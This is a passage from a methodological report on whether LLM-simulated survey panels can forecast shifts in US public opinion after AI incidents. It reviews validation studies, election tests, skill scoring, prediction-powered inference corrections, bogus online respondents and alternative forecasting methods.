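| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The result for average answers is good evidence that twins can handle new questions. Two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers reached correlations of 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so GPT-4.1 might conceivably have read about them, but the correlation was even higher without those ten, at 0.80. The estimate is still imprecise because there are so few questions, and the team gives a range of 0.34 to 0.90.

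The political result is harder to interpret. Conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differed on these mostly local questions, so even the two halves of the human sample agreed poorly about which questions divided conservatives from liberals. The software had also discarded valid simulated answers to four questions, an error the team corrected afterwards without generating new answers. With the predictions exactly as registered, the correlation for political differences is 0.36, level with the human ceiling, instead of about zero, while the correlation for average answers falls to 0.62. Because four questions change the political result this much, it can't settle whether the twins reproduce political differences. In an earlier trial on the 2024 survey, the twins got the direction of the political difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, which supports the view that they don't.

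A forecast of the reaction to an incident needs the size as well as the direction, and a panel can rank questions well but still get the percentages badly wrong. The distribution of simulated answers differed significantly from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the twins said they walked somewhere a few times a week, compared with 16% of residents, and 75% of the twins wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30% of residents. The twins were also much better at predicting which of two groups would give the higher answer than at predicting which questions would divide the groups most.

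**The twins also overstated what residents knew.** They predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighborhood, but the real figure was 56%. Across 11 neighborhoods, the predicted and actual shares of people who knew nothing about a place had a rank correlation of −0.36, so the panel tended to rank the neighborhoods in the wrong order. A forecaster should therefore not use a panel to predict what share of adults will hear about the hospital outage.

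The study did not test reactions to an event. The survey repeated 44 questions from 2025, and the average answers barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two years. The Baltimore result therefore applies to new questions in a year when opinion was stable, which is the easiest of the three kinds of novelty.

Six further questions, about difficulties with transport, were identical to questions from 2025, and the twins' prompts included the original answers. Every twin with a valid earlier answer repeated it. The predictions were excellent because people's answers hadn't changed, but they were the same predictions a no-change baseline would have given. If the twins' prompts in an outage panel include their September answers to the "too fast" question, the twins may repeat those answers whatever the news is. It would be sensible to leave those answers out of the prompts, or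 at least to compare the predicted shift with and without them.

### Verasight's reports

Verasight has run the longest public series of tests on simulated panels. The company sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulated ones fail. But it describes its methods in detail and publishes many of its prompts, so readers can judge whether its tests were fair.

In the first test, which wasn't entirely fair, Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, asked 1,500 people about a new proposal to limit local zoning rules so builders could put up more homes, and had GPT-4o-mini answer as simulated versions of the same people.

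| Answer | People | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Leave them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The panel got the more popular side wrong and missed everyone without an opinion. However, the prompt asked the model for each person's most likely answer, which hides less common answers such as "don't know". A panel that recorded the probability of each answer might have done better. The result is still relevant to AI incidents, because many people will be unsure about an event they have just heard of.

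In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs to the model's input, and switched to GPT-5. The fullest version came within a point of the human result on voting intentions for Congress, but it was the worst of the four versions on approval of Trump. On immigration, the simulated result was off by 11.3 points. Each of the three questions had a different best version, so choosing a version by its accuracy on one question would not have given the best version for the other two.

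The panel is also most accurate on politics. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with 2,000 people on 52 questions submitted by other researchers. The average error per answer option was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care. One of the least accurate results, with an error of 29 points, was on whether workers who know how to use AI are less likely to lose their jobs. A reaction to AI in hospitals would combine two subjects on which the panel had large errors. The *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, an earlier Verasight study of coffee brands and invented autumn drinks, also found larger errors than on political questions.

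The June 2026 report by Morris and colleagues comes closest to an incident test, because some of its 16 questions concerned recent events. For one question, respondents read that US forces had attacked Venezuela in January and captured its president, then reported how much they had heard about it. GPT-5.4's training data did not cover the attack, and the panel's error was 12.8 points, the largest on any question. The error was 4.6 points, below the average of 6.6, on whether military operations in Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money.

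These results fit the Baltimore result, though two questions are too few to establish a rule. The Venezuela question is about what people have heard, which simulated respondents predict poorly. The Iran question is about people's opinion of a president's war, which party loyalty largely predicts. If the same difference holds for AI incidents, a panel will be more useful for predicting how the news affects people who hear it than for predicting how many people hear it.

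Giving the panel current news made most answers worse. The simulated respondents treated the briefing, and the national percentages the model inferred from it, as instructions, so their answers became more alike. A vignette for an incident panel should therefore contain facts and no estimates of what the public thinks. Moving the panel's results halfway toward the model's separate estimate of the national percentages did help, especially on recent events. In a backtest, the model would have to make this estimate without web search.

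Increasing the panel from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the topline error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The errors by party were much larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Unlike the panels that exaggerated party differences, this one pulled both parties toward an even split. So a forecaster has to check whether each panel overstates or understates the party gap before correcting it.

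### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections have a definite result, and a model can't have copied it if the forecast was saved before the vote. For its November report, Verasight finalized its forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before election day. It created 1,000 simulated voters per state, adjusted them to match the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate how each would vote.

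| | Simulated panel | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Much of it came from a lean toward Republicans in both the panel and the polls. Without each method's average lean, the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the panel and 5.1 for the polls, so the panel would still have been less accurate, but by a smaller margin. The figures use preliminary results from two days after the election.

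The panel did worst on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These are less committed voters, the kind Renn says an event moves most. The panel also leaned toward Republicans, as one would expect of a panel adjusted to the 2024 electorate in a year when opinion moved toward the Democrats. Verasight's test doesn't prove that explanation, since the polls leaned the same way, but an incident panel built from old surveys could make the same mistake.

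The polls were an unusually weak benchmark. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that they anticipated a Democratic wave but underestimated its size. The accuracy of final polls varied widely by pollster. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) calculated average errors for the six closest Senate races, ranging from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Those polls came later and covered fewer races, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Verasight's, but they show that the meaning of "better than the polls" depends heavily on which polls are used.

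Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames most of the polling error on wrong guesses about who would vote. This problem wouldn't affect the outage forecast, which predicts the answers of all adults, so in that respect a later poll is easier to forecast than an election.

An academic test produced an error in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then had them decide in stages whether and how to vote for the House of Representatives. The panel put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, 10 points above the polling average of 8.7. But Morris reports that the Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 14 points, which would make the panel's error roughly 5 points, about the same as the polls'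 error.

That falls short of a clear success, since Jonaitis and colleagues simulated only one week and describe a leftward bias as a persistent problem. The comparison shows how much a panel's score depends on the target, and that two careful teams can simulate the same electorate in the same year and err in opposite directions.

Asking a model directly for national percentages worked better than simulating individuals on ordinary questions, but it isn't always accurate either. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used predictions that researchers had collected from models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine model versions they could compare overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favorably, typically by 10 to 15 points, and connecting models to the internet didn't consistently help. These models are old, though, and a constant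 error wouldn't affect a predicted change in opinion.

### Scoring predicted shifts

None of these tests measured how well a panel predicts the change that an event causes. For that, the forecaster can use the skill score from the experiments on messages, with the no-change baseline as the comparison. If *f* is the panel's forecast of the shift after event *i* and *o* is the observed shift, then

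$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - o_i)^2}{\sum_i o_i^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error of someone who always forecasts no change. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts as accurate as the baseline have a skill of 0, and a negative skill means the forecaster would have done better without the panel. With the polling averages as the baseline, the same formula gives Verasight's Senate panel a skill of 1 − 8.3²/6.4², or −0.68.

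Here is an invented test on three AI events.

| Event | Forecast shift | Observed shift | Panel's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +3 | 49 | 9 |
| B | +12 | +8 | 16 | 64 |
| C | +6 | −1 | 49 | 1 |
| Total | | | 114 | 74 |

The panel ranks the events correctly, from B with the largest rise to C with the smallest, so its rank correlation is 1. But it greatly overestimates the change every time. Its skill is therefore 1 − 114/74, or −0.54, which means it predicts less accurately than last month's poll. A company could truthfully advertise the rank correlation without revealing this.

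Halving the forecasts to 5, 6 and 3 points would raise the skill to 0.68. This score is fair only if the forecaster decided to halve them before seeing the results. If the forecaster instead estimates the best multiplier for each event from the other two, the skill is 0.25. The score is lower because two events are too few to estimate a multiplier well.

The skill score depends as much on the choice of events as on the panel. The panel's skill would be 0.75 on event B alone and −8.8 on the other two. People remember the events that changed public opinion, so a tester who picks events from memory will tend to pick ones like B, which make a panel that exaggerates shifts in opinion look good.

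Polling error also limits the score. The 4.1-point margin of error on the difference between two AP-NORC polls corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If true shifts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, even a perfect forecast of them would have an expected skill of about 0.67. A tester should report this limit alongside the panel's score, as the Baltimore team did with its split samples.

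### A backtest on the AI events of 2026

The year 2026 had enough AI news for a first backtest, and some of the polls already exist.

**Choosing the events.** Someone who hasn't looked at the polls should list the events by a fixed rule, such as every AI story that led at least two of five named news outlets on the same day. The rule would probably include the four chief executives' September 12 call for a slowdown. It should also include good news and stories that people forgot within a week, because a useful panel has to predict when opinion won't change. The tester should add dates without major AI news to measure how much the polls move without it.

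The model's measured knowledge cutoff should fall before the first event, so one with a cutoff in autumn 2025 would do. Downloadable weights are best because no company can update them during the test. The tester should fix the prompts, the descriptions and the correction for exaggeration before running any event, and write each vignette only from news published on the event's first day.

A frozen model becomes more out of date with every event. By September, its training data would include none of the warnings that had come before the chief executives' statement, although many people had heard them. The vignette can include a few lines of background, but whoever writes them has lived through the year and may emphasize what turned out to matter. A second person should write them from a dated news archive. Reporting skill separately for early and late events would also show whether it falls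 with time since the cutoff.

Testing the panel on an event requires human polls from before and after it, by the same pollster with the same wording, ideally within a month on either side. This is the hardest requirement to meet. Quinnipiac repeated its question about AI in daily life, but its two 2026 readings were six months apart, with other news in between. YouGov's two polls in May were closer together but worded differently. Surveys already under way when a story broke could supply some of the missing readings.

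The tester should score the panel's predictions for each party as well as for the whole country. *Trends in Perception of Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that national opinion moved by a point or less on two measures between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, Republicans became more favorable toward AI in health care and Democrats became less favorable. A panel that predicted no change would have been accurate to within a point on those national measures but would have missed the shifts within each party.

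A forecaster may be able to beat the no-change baseline just by knowing that bad news about AI makes people more worried. In the invented test, guessing +3 for every event would give a skill of 0.45, well above the panel's. The backtest should therefore also include a fixed guess based on the nuclear accidents and a forecast that continues the recent trend. If the panel can't beat those, its simulated answers haven't improved on simpler methods.

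A year of AI news might yield a dozen usable pairs of polls, and several would share a baseline poll or follow the same run of stories, so the uncertainty in the skill score would be large. To estimate it, the tester can repeatedly draw events at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score each time. Events that share a poll are drawn as a group.

The forecaster can then apply the same procedure to new incidents as they happen. On the day an incident breaks, the forecaster registers the predicted shifts in opinion for the whole country and each party, then adds the actual result when the pollster publishes it. The forecaster can use the newest model for this without measuring its cutoff, but has to register a forecast for every incident that meets the rule, including those that seem unlikely to change opinion.

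## Correcting the panel with human answers, and the alternatives to it

Even a panel with a poor record in backtests can be useful once a pollster has interviewed a few hundred real people. The forecaster can use their answers to estimate the panel's error and subtract it. For an incident forecast, however, those interviews have to take place after the incident.

### How the correction works

Suppose a pollster asks 300 randomly chosen adults AP-NORC's question on the night after hospital staff regain access to patient records, and 71% answer "too fast". The forecaster builds a simulated respondent from each person's description, shows it the vignette, and records the probability the model assigns to "too fast". These probabilities average 96%, so the panel overestimates the share for these 300 people by 25 points. The forecaster then runs the same model and prompt on several thousand other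 descriptions, which together represent all US adults. The probabilities now average 94%, and subtracting the 25-point error gives an estimate of 69%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to language models that predict human behavior. In a mixed-subjects design, human answers remain the standard and simulated ones only add information. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long made the same calculation with other kinds of predictions.

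The estimate is 69% instead of 71% because the 300 people, judging by their simulated counterparts, happened to be slightly more likely to answer "too fast" than adults in general. The correction uses only the difference between the panel's averages for the two groups, so the estimate would be the same if every simulated probability were 10 points lower.

Subtracting the full 2 points is a mistake if the panel is a poor guide to who gives which answer. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

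$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here *Ȳ* is the average answer of the *n* people interviewed, the second *f* is the average for their simulated counterparts, and the first *f* is the average for the *N* other simulated respondents. A weight of 0 ignores the panel, a weight of 1 gives 69%, and a weight of 0.5 gives 70%. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate:

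$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\Big) + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

The first term in the parentheses is the ordinary sampling error of the interviews. The second is the noise that the panel removes when simulated answers rise and fall with human ones, and the other two terms are noise that it adds. With the best weight and a very large panel, the variance shrinks to

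$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts.

### Why September's correction fails after the outage

Correcting the panel with AP-NORC's September poll would avoid new interviews, but it wouldn't account for exaggeration in the panel's response to the news or for people who never hear it. Suppose the panel's topline without the news was 74%, when the poll found 64%. With the main vignette, the panel's topline is 94%. Subtracting the old 10-point error gives 84%, while the exposure calculation, which allowed for both problems, gave 70%.

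Rearranging the subtraction shows what went wrong:

$$94 - (74 - 64) = 64 + (94 - 74) = 84$$

The old correction removes the panel's error about September but keeps its full predicted shift of 20 points. The result is right only if the real shift is also 20 points, and the size of that shift is what the forecaster was trying to find out. In the exposure calculation, exaggeration accounts for 10 of the 14 points between the two estimates, and people who don't hear of the outage account for the other 4. If the 70% estimate is correct, the panel's error grew from 10 points to 24 when the news broke.

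The 70% could be wrong too, since it depends on an invented figure for how many people hear the news and on a slope from GPT-4's predictions of old experiments. Only interviews after the outage can show whether it is right. If 70 out of 100 randomly chosen people answered "too fast", the margin of error would be about 9 points, which is small enough to rule out 84%. Telling 70% from 67% would take about 900 interviews.

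The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* assumes that the people interviewed come from the same population as the larger group. Weighting can correct for a different mix of ages or parties, but not for the change an incident causes in how people of the same age and party answer.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally to trusting a model on the basis that it matched people on earlier tasks. Even small errors can badly distort a comparison if they differ between the groups being compared. The paper cites a demonstration in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence intervals in the resulting analysis contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The outage forecast compares answers with and without the news, and the panel's error is probably very different in the two.

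It may still be possible to correct a panel without new human answers if the relationships between questions carry over from simulated people to real ones. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) learns from digital twins how answers to one question depend on answers to others, then applies that rule to real people's answers to the other questions. In a test on film ratings, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with real people's ratings of a film. Adding each person's other ratings to the prompt raised this to 0.41, and the best version of the new method reached 0.52.

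For the outage, the forecaster could use the twins to learn which September answers predict a "too fast" answer after the news, then apply that rule to the real September answers. This would help if, for example, distrust of technology companies predicts the reaction in the same way among twins and people. That may no longer hold if the incident changes the politics of AI. A higher correlation also shows only that the method better identifies which people will rate a film highly, while a topline forecast needs the right overall level.

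### What the panel adds to 300 interviews

By the variance formula, if ρ is 0.4 and the panel is very large, 300 interviews combined with the simulated answers are as precise as 300 ÷ (1 − 0.4²), or about 357, interviews alone. The margins of error below assume a simple random sample in which 70% answer "too fast".

| Correlation between people and their simulated counterparts | 300 interviews are worth | Margin of error |
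|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5.2 points |
| 0.2 | 313 | 5.1 points |
| 0.4 | 357 | 4.8 points |
| 0.6 | 469 | 4.1 points |
| 0.8 | 833 | 3.1 points |

A correlation of 0.4 is optimistic. Peng's twins averaged 0.20 on new questions, and film ratings are probably easier to predict than reactions to an outage. Even at 0.4, the margin of error shrinks by less than half a point. Human survey answers typically cost several dollars each (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*). At $5 each, the 57 interviews that the panel replaces would cost $285, so it may be simpler to buy them.

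Near-unanimous panels also limit how strongly simulated answers can correlate with human ones. If the forecaster records one answer per simulated respondent, and 94% of simulated respondents but only 70% of people answer "too fast", the correlation can't exceed 0.39. Recording each simulated respondent's probability of answering "too fast" avoids this limit, because a respondent at 99% and one at 85% still differ.

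The gains in published tests are about as small as the formula suggests. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and Hullman and colleagues report that the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of simulating answers to three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated averages missed the human ones by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 human answers to the same question and a tuned weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

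Most of the improvement came from the 100 people, whose answers would have given an unbiased estimate by themselves. Adding the panel increased precision by up to 14% for one method on diet, and by no more than 3% on the Supreme Court. Giving the panel full weight was worse than ignoring it, and on average reduced precision as much as discarding about a third or more of the interviews. The models were small, so better ones might add more. Krsteski and colleagues also found that when the number of human answers is fixed, it is better to use most of them for the correction than for fine-tuning.

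In Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, the correction reduced squared error by 3.6% on one survey and 1.5% on another. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of 133 in the second. The model was particularly unhelpful on polarized questions, such as those about Ukraine and Gaza, because it predicted the same answer for nearly every respondent.

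Ye and Yoganarasimhan improved their estimates further by using the model to decide how many interviews to give each question. If every question matters equally and costs the same, the number of interviews for each should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction. A question with four times the remaining variance therefore gets twice as many interviews. They predicted this variance from the wording of new questions, using a model trained on past surveys. Together with the correction, this reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%. Wrong predictions make the estimates less precise but don't bias them, so the approach is fairly safe for a survey about a novel incident, provided that different people can answer different questions.

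*PPI++* describes the tuned estimate as never worse than human answers alone. Mani and colleagues show that this isn't true of small samples, because the forecaster has to estimate the weight from the same few interviews. For normally distributed data, the panel helps only if its correlation with human answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is only 0.06 for 300 interviews, but it rises to 0.17 for the 36 or so people in such a sample who are neither Democrats nor Republicans. A panel with Peng's correlation of 0.20 would be only slightly above it.

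A larger panel still needs human answers to correct it. If 94% of 10,000 simulated respondents answer "too fast", the usual formula gives a margin of error of half a point, but the panel could still be off by 24 points. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, therefore choose how many simulated answers to count so that the confidence intervals contain the human result at the intended rate on average. That number is a rough measure of how many people the model can stand in for.

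Interviewing the same people again would probably help more than adding a simulated panel. Suppose the pollster re-interviews 300 people who answered AP-NORC's question in September, and 10% have switched to "too fast" while 4% have switched away from it. The shift is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. Comparing 300 new people with the whole September poll would give a margin of about 6 points. Simulated answers could reduce the 4.2-point margin further only if changes in the twins' answers correlate with changes in people's answers, as Chen and colleagues show for paired data. Twins that accurately predict who is worried about AI may not predict whose mind an outage will change.

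### Asking people how they would react

Before an incident happens, a forecaster can ask real people, instead of simulated ones, how they would react to it. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Yam and Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew survey that asked 5,023 US adults about seven hypothetical uses of AI. One question asked people to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and later learning that AI had made it, and to say whether they would like it more, like it less or not change their view. Responses to all seven scenarios were more negative than positive, but sizable shares of people said their view wouldn't change.

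Such answers show which uses of AI people dislike, but they predict changes in opinion poorly. For example, before Donald Trump's criminal conviction on May 30, 2024, pollsters asked people how they would vote if a jury convicted him. His support fell by 6 points on average under that hypothetical, according to Good Morning America, while Joe Biden's rose by only 1. In one poll, more than three-quarters of the people who said a conviction would make them less likely to vote for Trump were already voting for Biden. After the verdict, the race held steady for weeks, according to *Why Trump's Conviction Barely Registered in Polls* (2024).

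When asked how an event would change their views, many people instead express what they already think. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reported a poll in which 24% of Trump's supporters said that a conviction would make them *more* likely to vote for him, though they already supported him. Most voters had firm opinions of Trump, whereas people with no settled view of AI might change their minds more easily, but they may also be bad at predicting how much their views would change.

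Measuring people's reactions is better than asking people to predict them. The pollster randomly assigns half the sample to read about the fictional outage and the other half to read something dull, then asks everyone the "too fast" question. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates the effect of learning about the event, without a model's exaggeration. People must know that the story is fictional, which may weaken their reaction, and the experiment can't show how many people will hear about a real outage or what politicians will say. A mixed-subjects design can add simulated answers to both groups. The most useful result may be a slope for correcting the panel, which the forecaster can estimate by running the same story through the panel and comparing its shift in answers with the human one.

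### Forecasters, markets and models that read the news

People who make forecasts regularly can also predict the poll result without simulating anyone, by combining the nuclear record, the recent trend in AI polls, the news coverage and politicians' first statements. There is little direct evidence on how well they predict reactions to incidents. In the experiments on messages, GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasters', so human judgment isn't an obvious improvement on a panel there. But everyone in those experiments read the message and no politician responded to it, so forecasters couldn't use what they know about news and politics.

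A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens. If a contract on an AP-NORC result of at least 67% traded at 70 cents, and one on at least 70% traded at 45 cents, traders would be giving those outcomes chances of roughly 70% and 45%, and their median forecast would be a little above 69%. The price can change as soon as a senator speaks, while a simulated panel needs a new prompt. However, few people may want to trade on one survey question, and in a small market a single buyer can move the price. An AI company could afford to do this to make it look as if it has public support.

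A language model with web access can do the same job as a human forecaster in a few minutes. Unlike a model asked for each group's percentages after a fixed vignette, it can also look up how widely the news has spread and who has commented. Parikh and colleagues suggest that such a model might follow shifts in opinion as they happen instead of waiting for the next poll, but web access didn't consistently help in their election data.

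It would therefore be sensible to give the model September's 64%, the shifts after earlier accidents and the exact question, and ask for a range of likely changes instead of a new level. If another pollster has already published a poll on the incident, the model may use it, because a forecast for real use should include all the available evidence, but the forecaster should record that the model used it.

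### Overnight polls and bogus respondents

An overnight poll measures the reaction directly, but most of the cheapest and fastest polls use online opt-in samples, in which people sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. According to Pew Research Center, these rewards give people and organizations a reason to complete as many surveys as possible. The survey firm SSRS includes AI bots that fill in questionnaires among the sources of bad data, along with real people who answer at random or don't pay attention.

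Bogus respondents can severely distort estimates of rare opinions. In an opt-in poll, 20% of respondents under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% of young Americans agreed when Pew recruited people at random, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that such respondents can also distort estimates of common opinions, changing approval ratings by several points.

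Suppose 6% of an overnight sample choose among AP-NORC's three answers at random. If 70% of real people say "too fast", the poll will show about 68%. Compared with September's 64%, the shift looks like 4 points instead of 6. If the baseline came from the same opt-in source and were equally contaminated, most of the error would cancel and the measured shift would be 5.6 points. An overnight pollster should therefore compare the result with its own earlier polls wherever possible.

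Screening doesn't fully solve the problem of bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) used a survey of 11,114 adults to compare trap questions, a commercial prescreening system and matching people to voter records. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but none of the three methods worked reliably. Pew Research Center reports that trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of agreeing with every statement, while voter matching made it worse by removing genuine respondents.

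Bots are a particular problem for anyone correcting a simulated panel, because "human" answers written by language models may resemble the panel's own. If they do, the panel's error will look smaller than it is, and the correlation used to set the weight may look larger. Interviewing a small random sample at the same time, as SSRS does to detect bad data, is a much better safeguard than adding simulated respondents.

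A random sample isn't perfect either. AP-NORC's reported margin of 2.9 points is about 1.4 times what a simple random sample of 2,140 people would have. If the same ratio held for an overnight survey of 300 people, the margin would be about 7 points.

### Matching the method to the decision

The costs below are rough. The human surveys assume $5 per answer, except for the slower poll, which uses Gligorić's figure.

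| Method | Time | Cost | Main weakness for an incident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated panel | Hours | Tens of dollars | Exaggerates shifts and depends on the vignette |
| Real people read a vignette | Days | $5,000 for 1,000 people | Leaves out exposure and politicians |
| People predict their own reactions | Days | $5,000 for 1,000 people | Answers mostly express existing views |
| Human forecasters or a market | Hours to days | Varies widely | Little evidence on incidents |
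| Model that reads the news | Minutes | A few dollars | Uneven record on polls |
| Overnight opt-in poll | A day | $1,500 for 300 people | Bogus respondents, and too early for later statements |
| Slower, more careful poll | Weeks | $20,000 | Arrives after many decisions |

A simulated panel is best suited to **choosing questions**, because if it wrongly rejects one, the survey loses that question but doesn't report a false percentage. A pollster with room for five questions after the outage might draft thirty and want to drop any that nearly everyone will answer the same way. In the Baltimore test, Bafna and colleagues found that simulated averages were within 0.10 of human averages, on a 0-to-1 scale, for 14 of 22 new questions. The panel was worse at predicting which questions would produce varied answers, but fine-tuning on the previous year's survey raised the rank correlation between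 predicted and actual variation from 0.31 to 0.44.

**Preparing messages** needs both a panel and people. A hospital company with twenty draft apologies could use a panel to discard those that simulated patients find evasive, then test the best few on real people. The panel shouldn't pick the winner, because its predictions are less reliable for messages with similar aims. It will also tend to show differences between apologies that real patients would respond to in the same way. Hullman and colleagues cite a large replication study in which models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people.

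**Estimating a share** requires interviews after the incident. Until those are done, the forecaster can only publish a range, such as the 64% to 74% from the scenarios for political leaders. When the overnight result arrives, the forecaster can average it with the earlier forecast, weighting each by one divided by its variance. The forecast's range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with about 2.5 for 300 interviews if sampling is the only source of error. If 74% of the people interviewed answer "too fast", the weighted average with the earlier forecast of 69% is between 72% and 73%.

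This combined figure describes opinion on the first night, but AP-NORC's poll will come at least two weeks later. The forecaster still has to allow for the reaction fading, for people who haven't yet heard about the outage, and for leaders who haven't yet spoken. An overnight pollster can help account for people who haven't heard by asking respondents whether they know of the outage before describing it. Their answers would also replace the 60% guess in the exposure calculation with a measurement.
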